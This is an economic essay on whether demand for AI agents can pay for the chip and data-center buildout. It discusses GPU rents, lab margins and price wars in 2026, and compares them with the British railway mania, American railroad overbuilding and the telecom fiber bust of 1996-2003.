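The argument that agents will pay for the buildout depends on sellers being able to charge something close to a wage, but an agent-hour costs much less than that to supply. An H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If one H100 can run about 15 digital workers, as Epoch AI estimates, the compute for each worker costs about 18 cents an hour, while an engineer costs at least $50 an hour.

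The least valuable job that agents have to take determines which of the two numbers the price ends up near. Suppose employers have 5 million jobs for agents that are worth $50 an hour and 15 million that are worth $5. With only 3 million agents available, employers bid the price up toward $50. With 10 million, some agents have to take the $5 jobs, and because sellers offer identical agents, competition lowers the price to $5 even for employers who would have paid $50. With 30 million, a third of the agents have no work, and the price falls toward the running cost.

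The economist Pascual Restrepo develops the long-run version of this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could grow without. As compute expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Employers will not pay a person more than a computer would cost to do the same job, so wages converge to the value of the compute needed to replace a worker. Labor's share of total income falls toward zero.

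In this model, the price of an agent's work ends up equal to the wage for the same work, but both could be high or low. Restrepo values compute at its opportunity cost, which is what it could earn in its best other use, and this can be far above the cost of electricity. Dwarkesh Patel's case for expensive compute can serve as a reply to anyone who expects cheap agents soon. Chips are scarce, and if a larger workforce creates new work, as Patel expects, the number of $50 jobs grows with the number of agents. The two views differ mainly on timing and on how fast the good jobs run out.

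Prices in 2026 lie between the cost of compute and what a human would be paid for the same work. Anthropic charged nearly seven times what it cost to serve its tokens in the first half of the year, so competition had not pushed the price down to the cost of compute. But GPT-5 could do an hour of an engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, far less than the engineer's pay, and Anthropic's prices have fallen closer to the cost of compute since August.

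### What protects a lab's margin

A lab can charge more than its costs if its model is better than the alternatives, if customers find it hard to leave, or if there are few other sellers. The quality advantage is shrinking for ordinary tasks. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a firm that tracks AI computing prices, compares eleven open models with eight closed ones. It finds that, after adjusting for intelligence, the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Ember at 36 on its intelligence index and the larger Muse Wonder at 44, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task.

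Customers who run an open model on rented chips can get a million tokens of output for 12 to 35 cents, by Ornn's estimate, compared with roughly $10 for GPT-5. But that assumes the chips are always busy. A company that keeps them busy a quarter of the time pays 48 cents to $1.40, and it also needs engineers to run them. *State of AI* finds that even at prices near zero, many open models get little use because developers don't consider them reliable enough.

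Some customers can switch models more easily than others. On OpenRouter, a developer changes models by editing one line. A bank that has connected an agent to its payment systems, trained its staff and had its lawyers approve the contract has more to lose by switching. Even so, revenue has been shifting between Anthropic and OpenAI within a few months, which suggests that many large customers can switch quickly or already use both.

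Sellers have fought a price war even though there are few of them. A lab that has already reserved its compute, like the chip owner with idle machines, can make an extra sale at little cost. Du concludes that competition replaced technology as the driver of price cuts in May 2024, based on a statistical test for a break in the trend. The test can show that the trend changed, but not that competition caused the change.

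### Why chip rents rose while token prices fell

Phillips points out that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. That can happen because a chip's revenue depends on both the number of tokens it produces and their price. The world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents. The price of an agent-hour could therefore have fallen by more than 40 percent over that year without reducing revenue per chip.

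A chip earns less over time if token prices fall faster than its efficiency improves. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (2026) models phone companies that sell AI computing from chips in their networks. If token prices fall at the same rate as efficiency improves, the two effects cancel out. If prices fall twice as fast, revenue approaches zero by the end of the modeled period, however many chips the operator has. For example, if a chip's output doubles every year while the token price falls by three quarters, its income halves each year and is about 3 percent of the original after five years.

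Over a few months, falling token prices and rising compute rents reduce a lab's margin. Suppose a lab pays $15 for the compute behind tokens that it sells for $100, roughly Anthropic's position in the first half of 2026. A 49 percent price cut lowers its revenue to $51 and its margin from 85 to 71 percent. The rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48 percent between late August and late November, by Parekh's figures. If the lab also had to pay today's rents, its compute would cost about $22 and its margin would fall to 56 percent. This example overstates the squeeze, because part of the fall in token prices may come from customers moving to smaller models that are cheaper to run, and because labs rent much of their compute on older contracts.

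Phillips concludes that AI costs more to provide than customers pay for it, and that the gap is widening. The two prices have moved in opposite directions, which shows that margins are under pressure but not that they are negative. Anthropic's accounts indicate that when the price war began, it still earned much more from its tokens than it paid to serve them.

### Chip rents since 2024

GPU rents have already fallen sharply once. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley 2025) describes H100 rents falling from $8 an hour to about $3 as more than 300 providers entered the market. The $8 starting point overstates the fall, because one index of H100 rents was already at $3.06 in September 2024. The index fell to $2.36 by June 2025, and Amazon cut its own H100 prices by about 44 percent that month. The investor Tunguz found that the newer B200 cost only 28 cents an hour more than the H200 in November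 2025, when new supply arrived. By the second quarter of 2026, the difference was back to $1.80.

Demand for agents ended that surplus. H100 rents had risen 40 percent by spring 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Claude Code and open models, and to labs spending newly raised capital. Customers normally get a discount for a long commitment, but in April some businesses were paying more than the current hourly rate for long contracts to be sure of having chips at all, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

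Google's deal with SpaceX dates from the same shortage. The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google* reports from a regulatory filing that Google will pay that rate from October 2026 to June 2029. For about 110,000 chips, that is about $11.50 per chip-hour. Google called it "bridge capacity" to meet demand for its agent platform. Parekh reports that either side can end SpaceX's leases on 90 days' notice, so the deal is good evidence of a shortage in 2026 but weak evidence about 2029.

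In November, rents for several chips began to fall. SpaceX cut its price by 20 to 35 percent for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Its small customers now pay about as much as Google does. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the going rate. Ornn's rent index fell 9 percent for the B200 and 16 percent for the H200 from their peaks earlier that month. For the newer B300, it fell 24 percent from mid-October.

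Other observers think this was a brief dip. On November 19 the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to its chips, which returned some capacity to the market. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, quotes one cloud executive's estimate of perhaps one gigawatt. That would power about 1.4 million H100e, or 3 percent of the world's stock. Three index companies saw no sign of weaker demand, and the B200 still rents for much more than it did three months ago. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says the company's average GPU rental price is rising, though he has an interest in saying so because he has chips to rent out. *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer are getting cheaper and some large, tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive.

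Over a longer period, rental prices for old chips have done worse than those for new ones. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. Some of the price rise for the newest group of chips comes from the B200 and B300 joining it, rather than from any one chip getting more expensive.

| Chip and measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| B200, Ornn (reported by Сизов) | $6.38, early September 2026 | $8.92, early December 2026 |
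| B200, SemiAnalysis (reported by Сизов) | $5.52, early September 2026 | $6.62, early December 2026 |
| Small Blackwell clusters, SpaceX (Parekh) | $15–15.50 | $10–12, late November 2026 |
| Chips released since 2024, advertised (Sarı) | $2.12, October 2024 | $5.45, November 2026 |
| Chips from 2020–2023, advertised (Sarı) | $1.35, October 2024 | $1.60, November 2026 |
| Older chips, advertised (Sarı) | $1.77, October 2024 | $1.06, November 2026 |

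B200s rent for far more than the owner of a new one needs to break even. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so at $23,000 per H100e it costs about $57,500. At $8.92 an hour, the owner recovers that in nine months of continuous use, which matches the payback time in 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Over five years at 60 percent utilization, the owner would need only about $2.33 an hour before interest and staff, so the rent could fall by nearly three quarters and still cover the chip's cost. This margin is also why so many companies are ordering chips.

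### Rented, busy and efficient

Utilization can mean the share of chips that are rented, the share of time that rented chips are busy, or the share of its maximum computing speed that a busy chip reaches. If 95 percent of a company's chips are rented, customers keep them busy 70 percent of the time, and a busy chip runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed, the fleet delivers about 27 percent of its theoretical maximum.

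Cloud companies rarely publish how busy their chips are, so the best measurements come from individual training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model that Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100s. The cluster spent over 90 percent of its time on useful training work, but it did only 38 to 43 percent of the calculations its chips could theoretically have done. Dean assumes 40 percent for AI 2027. These figures are for training, which runs day and night, while chips that serve customers have quiet hours and often wait for data from memory.

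SpaceX rented out chips that it had difficulty using well itself. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that the company ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the Colossus 1 data center to its other sites. It rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, in a deal that also includes part of a second site. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000 H100e, so Anthropic pays at most about $5.70 per H100e-hour.

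A chip's owner cares first about whether the chip is rented. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the owner's accounts show full utilization until the contract ends, even if the customer leaves most of the chips idle. Some customers are now trying to recover part of the money by subletting. Brokers say some AI startups appear to have reserved more servers than they need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. When startups sublet those servers, the supply on the market increases without any new construction.

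High utilization at the labs is also weak evidence of customer demand. A lab can use chips that customers leave idle for research, so its machines can be fully busy while sales fall. More efficient use also adds to supply. Raising the efficiency of busy chips across the industry from 40 to 60 percent would have the same effect as adding 50 percent more chips.

### How to recognize a glut

A glut would lower rents even for large clusters of the newest chips, and would keep lowering them for longer than a one-time release of capacity could explain. Falling rents for old chips are not enough to show a glut, because better chips keep arriving. By early December, the clearest cuts were for small clusters and H200s. The fall in the B300 index is more worrying, since the B300 is one of the newest chips on the market.

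Prices for future delivery may give an earlier warning. In April, customers paid extra to secure chips in advance. SpaceX, by contrast, has offered H200s for early 2027 at less than the current rate, though a discount on an aging chip is normal. Similar discounts on new chips would signal that owners expect rents to fall.

Idle hardware is a less reliable sign of a glut than falling rents. The Chinese report that gives the nine-month payback also warns that chip makers may soon supply more chips than data centers can install. Chips waiting for a building or a power connection earn nothing, but rents for installed chips would stay high because customers would still be short of computing. In a glut, installed and powered chips sit idle and their rents fall.

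Nvidia's sales would probably show the problem late. The company has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, according to the same report, and these guarantees can keep orders coming after the customers' prospects have worsened. Token sales are a better guide. If the labs cut prices again and usage grows too slowly to raise their revenue, they will have less to spend on rent when their contracts come up for renewal.

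## Railways in Britain and the United States

Railways provide a long record of what happens when companies build expensive infrastructure faster than customers take it up. British companies more than tripled the length of their network between 1843 and 1850, and most of their investors did badly. American companies overbuilt repeatedly until the 1890s.

### Why investors expected 10 percent

*This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) describes how Britain's first railway boom, in the 1830s, was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. The boom looked like a failure at first. Six large lines cost £11.6 million, twice what their engineers had estimated, and in 1843 they earned 4.5 percent on that money instead of the planned 10.3 percent. Dividends then rose, and by 1845 several lines were paying 10 percent, which shareholders came to regard as normal.

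The forecasters of the 1830s had also done well, partly by luck. These "traffic takers" posted observers on the roads for two weeks to count stagecoaches, estimated the number of passengers, and doubled it. They usually assumed that each passenger would pay two pence a mile. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, finds that their revenue forecasts for the mid-1830s lines were within 5 or 10 percent of actual revenue by about 1845, because large errors had canceled out. In early 1843, for example, the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50 percent more passengers than forecast, but they made shorter trips and paid 35 percent less per mile.

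Railway managers talked about passenger numbers but rarely about fares. Almost everyone came to believe that traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations," so investors in the 1840s treated the official forecasts as a minimum. Token counts can mislead AI investors in the same way when token prices are falling.

### The flood of new companies

From 1843, good harvests and low interest rates gave people money to invest. A new railway company needed an act of Parliament because it had to be able to force landowners to sell, so the acts are a good record of the boom.

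| Year | Miles authorized | Railway investment | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8M | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0M | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1M | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0M | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9M | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1M | 5.7% |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1M | 2.5% |

The GDP shares are calculated from Odlyzko's figures. For comparison, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, a little over 2 percent of US output, though they spend some of it abroad. According to Odlyzko, about twice as many people were building railways at the peak in 1847 as were serving in the British Army.

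Investors could commit to this much building because they paid for shares in installments. A subscriber with £100 could sign up for £1,000 of shares by putting down 10 percent, and owed the other £900 whenever the company "called" for it. If the market value of the completed investment rose by a tenth, the subscriber doubled the deposit. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that these part-paid shares amplified the boom by letting investors finance many companies at once, and that the calls later pushed share prices down. AI companies have made similar commitments. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion and holds $131 billion of the money it raised, so it has to pay most of the bill from future sales or new funding.

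British railway share prices peaked in August 1845 and had fallen by two thirds by April 1850. Spending did not peak until 1847, because by then companies had their acts of Parliament and their contractors, and shareholders were obliged to pay further instalments on their shares. Even in 1850, when hardly anyone wanted new lines, companies spent as much as in 1845. Finishing a half-built line made sense if the remaining cost was low enough relative to the expected profit. Suppose a company had spent £1 million, needed another £200,000, and expected the finished line to make a profit of £20,000 a year. The last £200,000 would return 10 percent a year, even though the whole investment would return less than 2 percent.

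A fall in AI share prices might therefore take a year or two to show up in the number of new data centers, especially where builders have already ordered the equipment.

### Forecasts that counted the same passengers

The lines that Parliament authorized in 1845 were expected to cost £40.9 million and take in £4.67 million a year. After running costs, that would leave £2.85 million, a return of 7 percent. Odlyzko applies the same ratio of revenue to cost to the roughly 4,000 miles that companies added by 1850, which gives a revenue forecast of £9.1 million a year. The new lines took in £6 million at most, about a third less.

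That shortfall alone would have cut the return from 7 to about 4.5 percent. But construction also cost about 50 percent more than planned, and running costs took half of revenue instead of about 40 percent. With revenue 35 percent below forecast, the return becomes

11.4% × 0.65 / 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

where 11.4 percent is the forecast revenue as a share of the forecast cost.

Odlyzko thinks competition between lines was the largest cause of the missing revenue. Suppose 100,000 people a year traveled by coach between two towns. A traffic taker would forecast 200,000 railway passengers, which might be about right for one line. If three companies each built a line based on that forecast, they would together expect 600,000 passengers, so their plans could not all come true even if each looked sensible on its own. One line had expected a monopoly of the traffic to Harrogate, in Yorkshire, but had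 to share it with two others.

Adding up the railway plans would have shown that they assumed far more revenue than demand was likely to provide. Stagecoaches in England and Wales provided about 358 million passenger-miles in 1834. Twice that traffic at two pence a mile would bring in £6 million a year, and Odlyzko allows another £3 million for freight, for a total of £9 million. The traffic takers' forecasts implied at least £24 million a year for the whole industry by about 1850, and investors who hoped for a 10 percent return needed £30–60 million.

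Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, published a simpler version of this sum in October 1846. He calculated that the 9,000 miles of railway then planned would need £27 million a year from customers to earn even a 5 percent profit, and that the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He gave the point about 200 words in a very long article, and almost nobody took it up.

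The same comparison is less discouraging for AI. The buildout in AI 2027 needs $800 billion a year, about 1.5 percent of the world's wages, whereas the railway plans needed several times what people had been paying for coach travel. Even with such a large potential market, individual companies could still build too much. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each build enough data centers to serve half of all accounting firms, at least one of them will have unused capacity.

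### Whether investors should have known

Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, used the lists of subscribers that companies had to give Parliament to examine who funded the railways. Women and clergymen put up 1.2 percent of the capital. Merchants put up 30.7 percent, and the largest 1 percent of investors provided almost a third. These figures count against the traditional story, which blames the losses on widows, clergymen and other people who knew nothing about business. Insiders also didn't simply unload bad shares on outsiders, since members of the committees promoting new railways subscribed nearly a third of the capital in the sample, and the lines they chose did worse than average in the long run.

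The lists record only the original subscribers. Campbell and Turner could follow later trading at only one company, the Great Western Railway, where women and inexperienced investors were more likely than merchants to buy late and lose money. So inexperienced investors lost money in the boom, but they didn't finance it.

Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, goes further, arguing that investors priced railway shares sensibly given what they could foresee. Suppose a railway share costs £200 and pays a dividend of £6, or 3 percent, while shares in a gas company pay 4 percent. If the railway dividend rises to £8 within two years, the buyer will also get 4 percent, so the share may be fairly priced even though it looks too expensive at first.

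Campbell compared railways with other companies in each of 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. On dividends alone, railway shares were overpriced in 80 of those weeks. When he allowed for the next two years of dividend growth, they were overpriced in none, but when he allowed for six years, they were overpriced in 41. Investors had foreseen the rise in average dividends from 4.4 percent of the shares' face value at the start of 1843 to 7.3 percent in July 1847, but not the fall to 2.9 percent by the end of 1850.

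Odlyzko and Campbell disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen that the new lines would disappoint. Odlyzko thinks the figures published by mid-1846 were enough to show it. Campbell points instead to the potato blight, the financial crisis of 1847 and uncertainty about how many lines Parliament would allow.

Odlyzko has the better argument about late 1846 and 1847, when Parliament had already authorized most of the new lines and Lardner's calculation was in print. He admits that the evidence was less conclusive in 1845, when shares peaked. His own method would also have been too pessimistic, putting the industry's 1851 revenue at no more than £9 million. The companies actually took in £14.4 million, because the economy grew in a way that the traffic takers' method ignored.

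Campbell's test covers established railways that already paid dividends, so it provides little evidence about the new lines that lost the most. Predicting two years of dividends correctly was also not much use to anyone buying an asset that needed decades to pay for itself. The subscribers were mostly experienced people who made the same mistake, so the skill of today's technology companies should not be much comfort.

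### The traffic that came later

The railways did eventually find their customers. The table uses Odlyzko's figures for the whole industry.

| Year | Miles open | Capital invested to date | Revenue | Revenue per £100 invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | £67.5M | £4.5M | £6.70 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5M | £6.1M | £6.90 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £204.4M | £9.8M | £4.80 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8M | £12.7M | £5.20 |
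| 1855 | 8,280 | £297.6M | £20.5M | £6.90 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £348.1M | £26.4M | £7.60 |

British railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the capital invested almost tripled. Each £100 of capital did not bring in as much as it had in 1845 until 1855. In 1846 the merchant and politician James Morrison guessed that railway profits might reach £28 million a year in 20 or 30 years, and they reached that level in 1875.

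Investors in the established railways earned almost nothing in the meantime. From 1843 to 1850 their total return, including dividends, was about 7 percent, against 57 percent for a group of other large companies, according to Campbell. The lines that companies added during the boom did the most harm. An inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway found that its older lines earned a little over 7 percent and those authorized in 1846 less than 0.1 percent. (For the lines of 1845, Odlyzko reports 4.15 percent and Campbell 0.6 percent from the same inquiry.)

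Travelers and shippers did much better than shareholders. A second line between two towns gave them more trains and often lower fares, but it took customers from the first line. Campbell notes that the new railways helped the economy by shortening journeys, but that shareholders got little of the benefit. The duplication was wasteful, yet Odlyzko (2016) doubts that a government plan would have done better, because most experts in the 1840s misunderstood how demand would grow.

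The losses did not put investors off for long. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another boom, helped by opaque accounts and new kinds of financing, that added about as many miles of railway as the 1840s boom.

### Fishlow's test in the American Midwest

The usual account of railroads in the United States was that companies built them through empty country before farmers settled there. The economic historian Albert Fishlow tested this account for the years before the Civil War in *American Railroads and the Transformation of the Ante-Bellum Economy* (1965). He reasoned that if companies had built ahead of demand, new lines would have earned poor profits at first and better ones as the land filled up, private investors would have needed large subsidies, and companies would have laid much of their track where few people lived.

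Fishlow mostly found the opposite. Midwestern lines generally earned respectable profits soon after they opened. Companies built first through counties that already grew a lot of wheat and corn, and extended their lines as settlement spread. Some received public aid, notably the Illinois Central, which got a large grant of federal land, but most of the region's early lines did not depend on that much help.

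Farmers had often bought land and settled where they expected a railroad to come, so there were crops to carry by the time it opened. They took much of the risk that the line would be late or go somewhere else. Later comparisons of Midwestern counties fit this account. The arrival of a railroad had little or no effect on population density, though it explains more than half of the growth in the share of people living in towns.

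By this test, the AI chips running in 2026 are not ahead of demand either, since the owner of a B200 can recover its price in about nine months at current rents. But the test covers only capacity already in operation. British railways would have passed it in 1845, when existing lines were profitable and their dividends were rising. The trouble came from the lines investors were ordering at the time.

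### Panics, rate wars and receiverships

After the Civil War, American companies built much faster, and some did build ahead of demand. The network doubled from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1873. The Northern Pacific planned a line through thinly settled country from Lake Superior to the Pacific, and the bank Jay Cooke & Company financed it by selling bonds. When the bank could no longer find enough buyers, it failed in September 1873 and set off a panic. Over the next few years, railroads with roughly a fifth of the country's mileage went into receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run a bankrupt company while its creditors sort out their claims.

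Building picked up again, and companies added more than 70,000 miles in the 1880s. Some new lines ran beside old ones. The West Shore Railroad followed the New York Central up the Hudson River and across New York State to Buffalo. The two fought a rate war, and the West Shore went bankrupt in 1884, the year it reached Buffalo. The New York Central took it over in 1885.

Like chip owners in a glut, railroads had high fixed costs and kept undercutting each other. They tried to stop by pooling revenue. In the Iowa Pool, which began in 1870, three railroads between Chicago and Omaha each kept about half of its revenue from the route to cover expenses, and they divided the rest equally. A railroad that won extra customers by cutting its rates had to share the proceeds. Larger pools followed, but members cheated by giving big shippers secret rebates, and courts would not enforce the agreements.

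Farmers and small shippers hated the system. They often paid more for a short trip on a line without competition than others paid for a long trip between two big cities. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates, banned rebates and pools, made railroads publish their prices and created a federal commission to oversee them. The ban on rebates helped the railroads' investors by making secret price cuts harder, but the ban on pools hurt them by taking away the railroads' main method of sharing out traffic.

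Another panic began in 1893, and the Union Pacific, the Northern Pacific and the Santa Fe all failed. By mid-1894, 192 railroads were in receivership, with about 41,000 miles of track, nearly a quarter of the network. Overbuilding contributed, but so did investors' fear that the United States would abandon the gold standard.

Bankrupt railroads kept running trains, which hurt their solvent competitors. A railroad in receivership could stop paying interest on much of its debt, so it could afford to charge less than a rival that still paid. If a company that rents out AI chips went bankrupt, its chips would probably stay on the market too and keep pushing rental prices down.

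Demand for rail freight grew almost sevenfold, from 11.7 billion ton-miles in 1870 to 80 billion in 1890, while the average charge for moving a ton one mile fell from 2.18 to 0.92 cents. Freight revenue therefore almost tripled, from about $255 million to $736 million. But the network more than tripled, from about 53,000 to 164,000 miles, so revenue per mile of track fell from roughly $4,800 to $4,500. Other prices fell too, which helped railroads with their running costs but not with their debts, which were fixed in dollars.

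### How far the comparison goes

AI revenue is growing much faster than railway revenue ever did. In 1845, British investors needed the industry's revenue to rise five- to tenfold in about five years, but it only doubled. Anthropic and OpenAI together increased their revenue more than fivefold in one year. If growth stayed close to that rate, customers could absorb in months the kind of surplus capacity that railways took a decade to fill. Growth has slowed since September, which makes this less certain.

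Computing is also less tied to a place. A railway between two small towns could carry only the traffic between them, and if there was too little, the owner couldn't move the track to a busier route. A data center can serve a law firm one day and a drug company the next, so it is less likely to stand idle while customers elsewhere go short. But data center owners also face more competition than the owner of a village's only railway, who had a monopoly there.

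Railways had a great advantage over chips because track lasts much longer. A line that opened in 1848 still carried trains when traffic caught up in 1855, and with maintenance it carried them for decades more. On the same timeline, a chip with a five-year life would have been scrapped in 1853, two years before demand arrived.

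## Fiber-optic networks from 1996 to 2003

Fiber-optic cable lasts for decades, like railway track, and engineers can increase its capacity without digging it up. Between 1996 and 2000, American telecom companies more than doubled the length of their fiber routes, while new equipment raised the capacity of a single strand twentyfold. Internet traffic was doubling every year, much faster than any other communications service was growing, but still too slowly to save many of the companies that had built the networks.

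### Why so many companies built at once

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local and long-distance phone companies into each other's markets and required the regional phone companies to lease parts of their networks to new rivals. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to new rules and new technology, which made forecasts for the industry highly uncertain and ultimately highly inaccurate.

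Publicly traded telecom companies increased their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, 2004). Between 1990 and 2000, the number of companies with nationwide fiber networks grew from four to ten, and the number of long-haul companies serving Chicago grew from about five to twenty. In Washington, D.C., so many companies dug up the same streets one after another that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching, Gerena reports.

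Each company had good reasons to build a lot. Doms points out that a network connecting twenty cities is worth more than two separate networks of ten, so companies that built networks built large ones. They also hoped that whoever finished first would win the market. And because digging was most of the cost, they put far more strands in each trench than they needed. For example, if digging costs $100,000 a mile and each strand adds $200, a cable with 4 strands costs $100,800 a mile and one with 96 strands costs $119,200. The larger cable costs 18 percent more, but it could save the company from having to dig again in five years.

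Then the capacity of each strand jumped. A strand carries data as pulses of light, and until 1996 it could carry only one wavelength. Wavelength multiplexing sends many wavelengths down the same strand, and equipment at the far end separates them. In 1996 the best systems carried 8 wavelengths at 2.5 gigabits per second each, or 20 gigabits per second in total. By 2000 they carried 160 wavelengths, or 400 gigabits per second. Every company that owned a cable already in the ground could multiply its capacity by buying new equipment for the ends.

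### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Builders expected Internet traffic to fill this capacity because nearly everyone believed traffic was doubling every three or four months. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998) put the doubling time at 100 days, and the Associated Press reported the figure as something "the government said."

The claim had little evidence behind it. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) points out that the department's footnote cites a December 1997 phone interview with John Osborn of J.D. Power, a market research company. A few pages later, the department credits UUNet, WorldCom's Internet subsidiary, which ran one of the largest backbones (the long-distance links between cities). Odlyzko's *off-topic* (2010), a post to a mailing list for network engineers, traces that second reference to a paper by the software company Inktomi,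 which attributes the claim to Mike O'Dell of UUNet.

According to Odlyzko, O'Dell and a colleague were usually talking about the capacity of UUNet's own network, not traffic on the whole Internet. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

Network capacity can grow much faster than traffic. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* gives the example of the link between Swiss universities and the United States. From May 1996 to February 2001, the link's capacity grew 165 percent a year and its traffic grew 88 percent a year, so the share of capacity in use fell by about four fifths.

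Better figures were available by 1998. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that Internet traffic was growing about 100 percent a year. The table compares later estimates from *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) with what the popular claim would have meant.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1997 |
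|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9–7.9 million |

Traffic that doubles every year grows 8-fold in three years (2³), while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 1,980-fold (2^(1,095/100)). By then the two forecasts differ by a factor of almost 250.

The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996. Backbone traffic rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling every 112 days. People kept quoting the rate from those two exceptional years afterward. Some experts thought Coffman and Odlyzko's figures were too low. Larry Roberts, who had led the building of the Internet's predecessor, estimated that traffic was growing fourfold a year in early 2001, according to Caslon's *Networks guide*. Even at that rate, traffic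 would grow only 64-fold in three years.

Anyone could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months with simple arithmetic. Odlyzko calculates that if traffic had grown at that rate, or sixteenfold a year, from the end of 1994, each of 500 million users would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet in late 2000 the head of Level 3, one of the biggest fiber builders, still told financial analysts that the doubling proved supply could not keep up with demand.

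### Supply and demand by 2000

The builders also tended to apply the Internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that voice calls still made up more than half of long-distance traffic at the end of 2000. Voice traffic was growing only about 10 percent a year.

| | Growth from 1996 to 2000 |
|---|---|
| Route miles of fiber | 2.2-fold |
| Capacity of one strand with the best equipment | 20-fold |
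| Potential capacity (the first two rows multiplied) | about 45-fold |
| Internet traffic | 13- to 23-fold |
| Internet and voice traffic together (calculated) | about 2-fold |
| Internet traffic, had it doubled every 100 days | about 25,000-fold |

Multiplexing alone could have handled most of the actual growth in Internet traffic without any new trenches, though a 45-fold increase in capacity was far too small for the growth in the popular forecast. The 45-fold figure leaves out the extra strands in newer cables. It describes potential capacity, since owners had to buy equipment for every wavelength they used. But they could add wavelengths whenever a customer appeared, and this limited what any of them could charge.

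Hogendorn (2003), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, questions whether companies built too many networks. If one company digs from New York to Chicago, another digs from Chicago to Denver, and they swap some fiber strands, each can advertise a network from New York to Denver, although there is only one trench. Hogendorn separated the miles that companies owned from those they shared through swaps and leases, and found that entry was excessive only in the shared miles. Some of the ten national networks therefore had fewer duplicate trenches than their advertised routes suggested. This attributes more of the excess capacity to the number of strands and advances in equipment, and less to duplicate trenches, but the total capacity is the same.

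### How much of the fiber was in use

Accounts of the bust often say that less than 5 percent of the fiber was "lit," meaning it had working equipment at its ends. The figure probably comes from a 2002 estimate by TeleGeography, a telecom research firm, that 2.7 percent of installed fiber was in use.

A fiber route can be busy and profitable even when little of its capacity is in use. Suppose a cable has 96 strands and its owner has lit 4 of them, each carrying 8 wavelengths out of a possible 160. About 4 percent of the strands are lit, and the cable carries about 0.2 percent of what it could. Because spare strands cost so little, such low utilization does not mean that companies wasted 95 percent of their money, and Doms argues that it does not show they were irrational in how much fiber they installed.

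The dark fiber shows how long a surplus can last when technology keeps improving. If 2.7 percent of the fiber is in use, traffic doubles every year and each strand's capacity stays the same, the network fills in a little over five years. But the best equipment kept improving by about 60 percent a year after 2000. If owners keep upgrading, the number of strands they need grows by only 25 percent a year, and the network takes about 16 years to fill. Coffman and Odlyzko were more hopeful in 2001 and thought supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years.

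### The bust

Investors began to realize in 2000 that capacity far exceeded traffic. Over the next two years, wholesale bandwidth prices on the busiest routes fell by about 90 percent. If traffic quadrupled over the same period, a company that kept its market share carried four times as much data for 40 percent of its former revenue.

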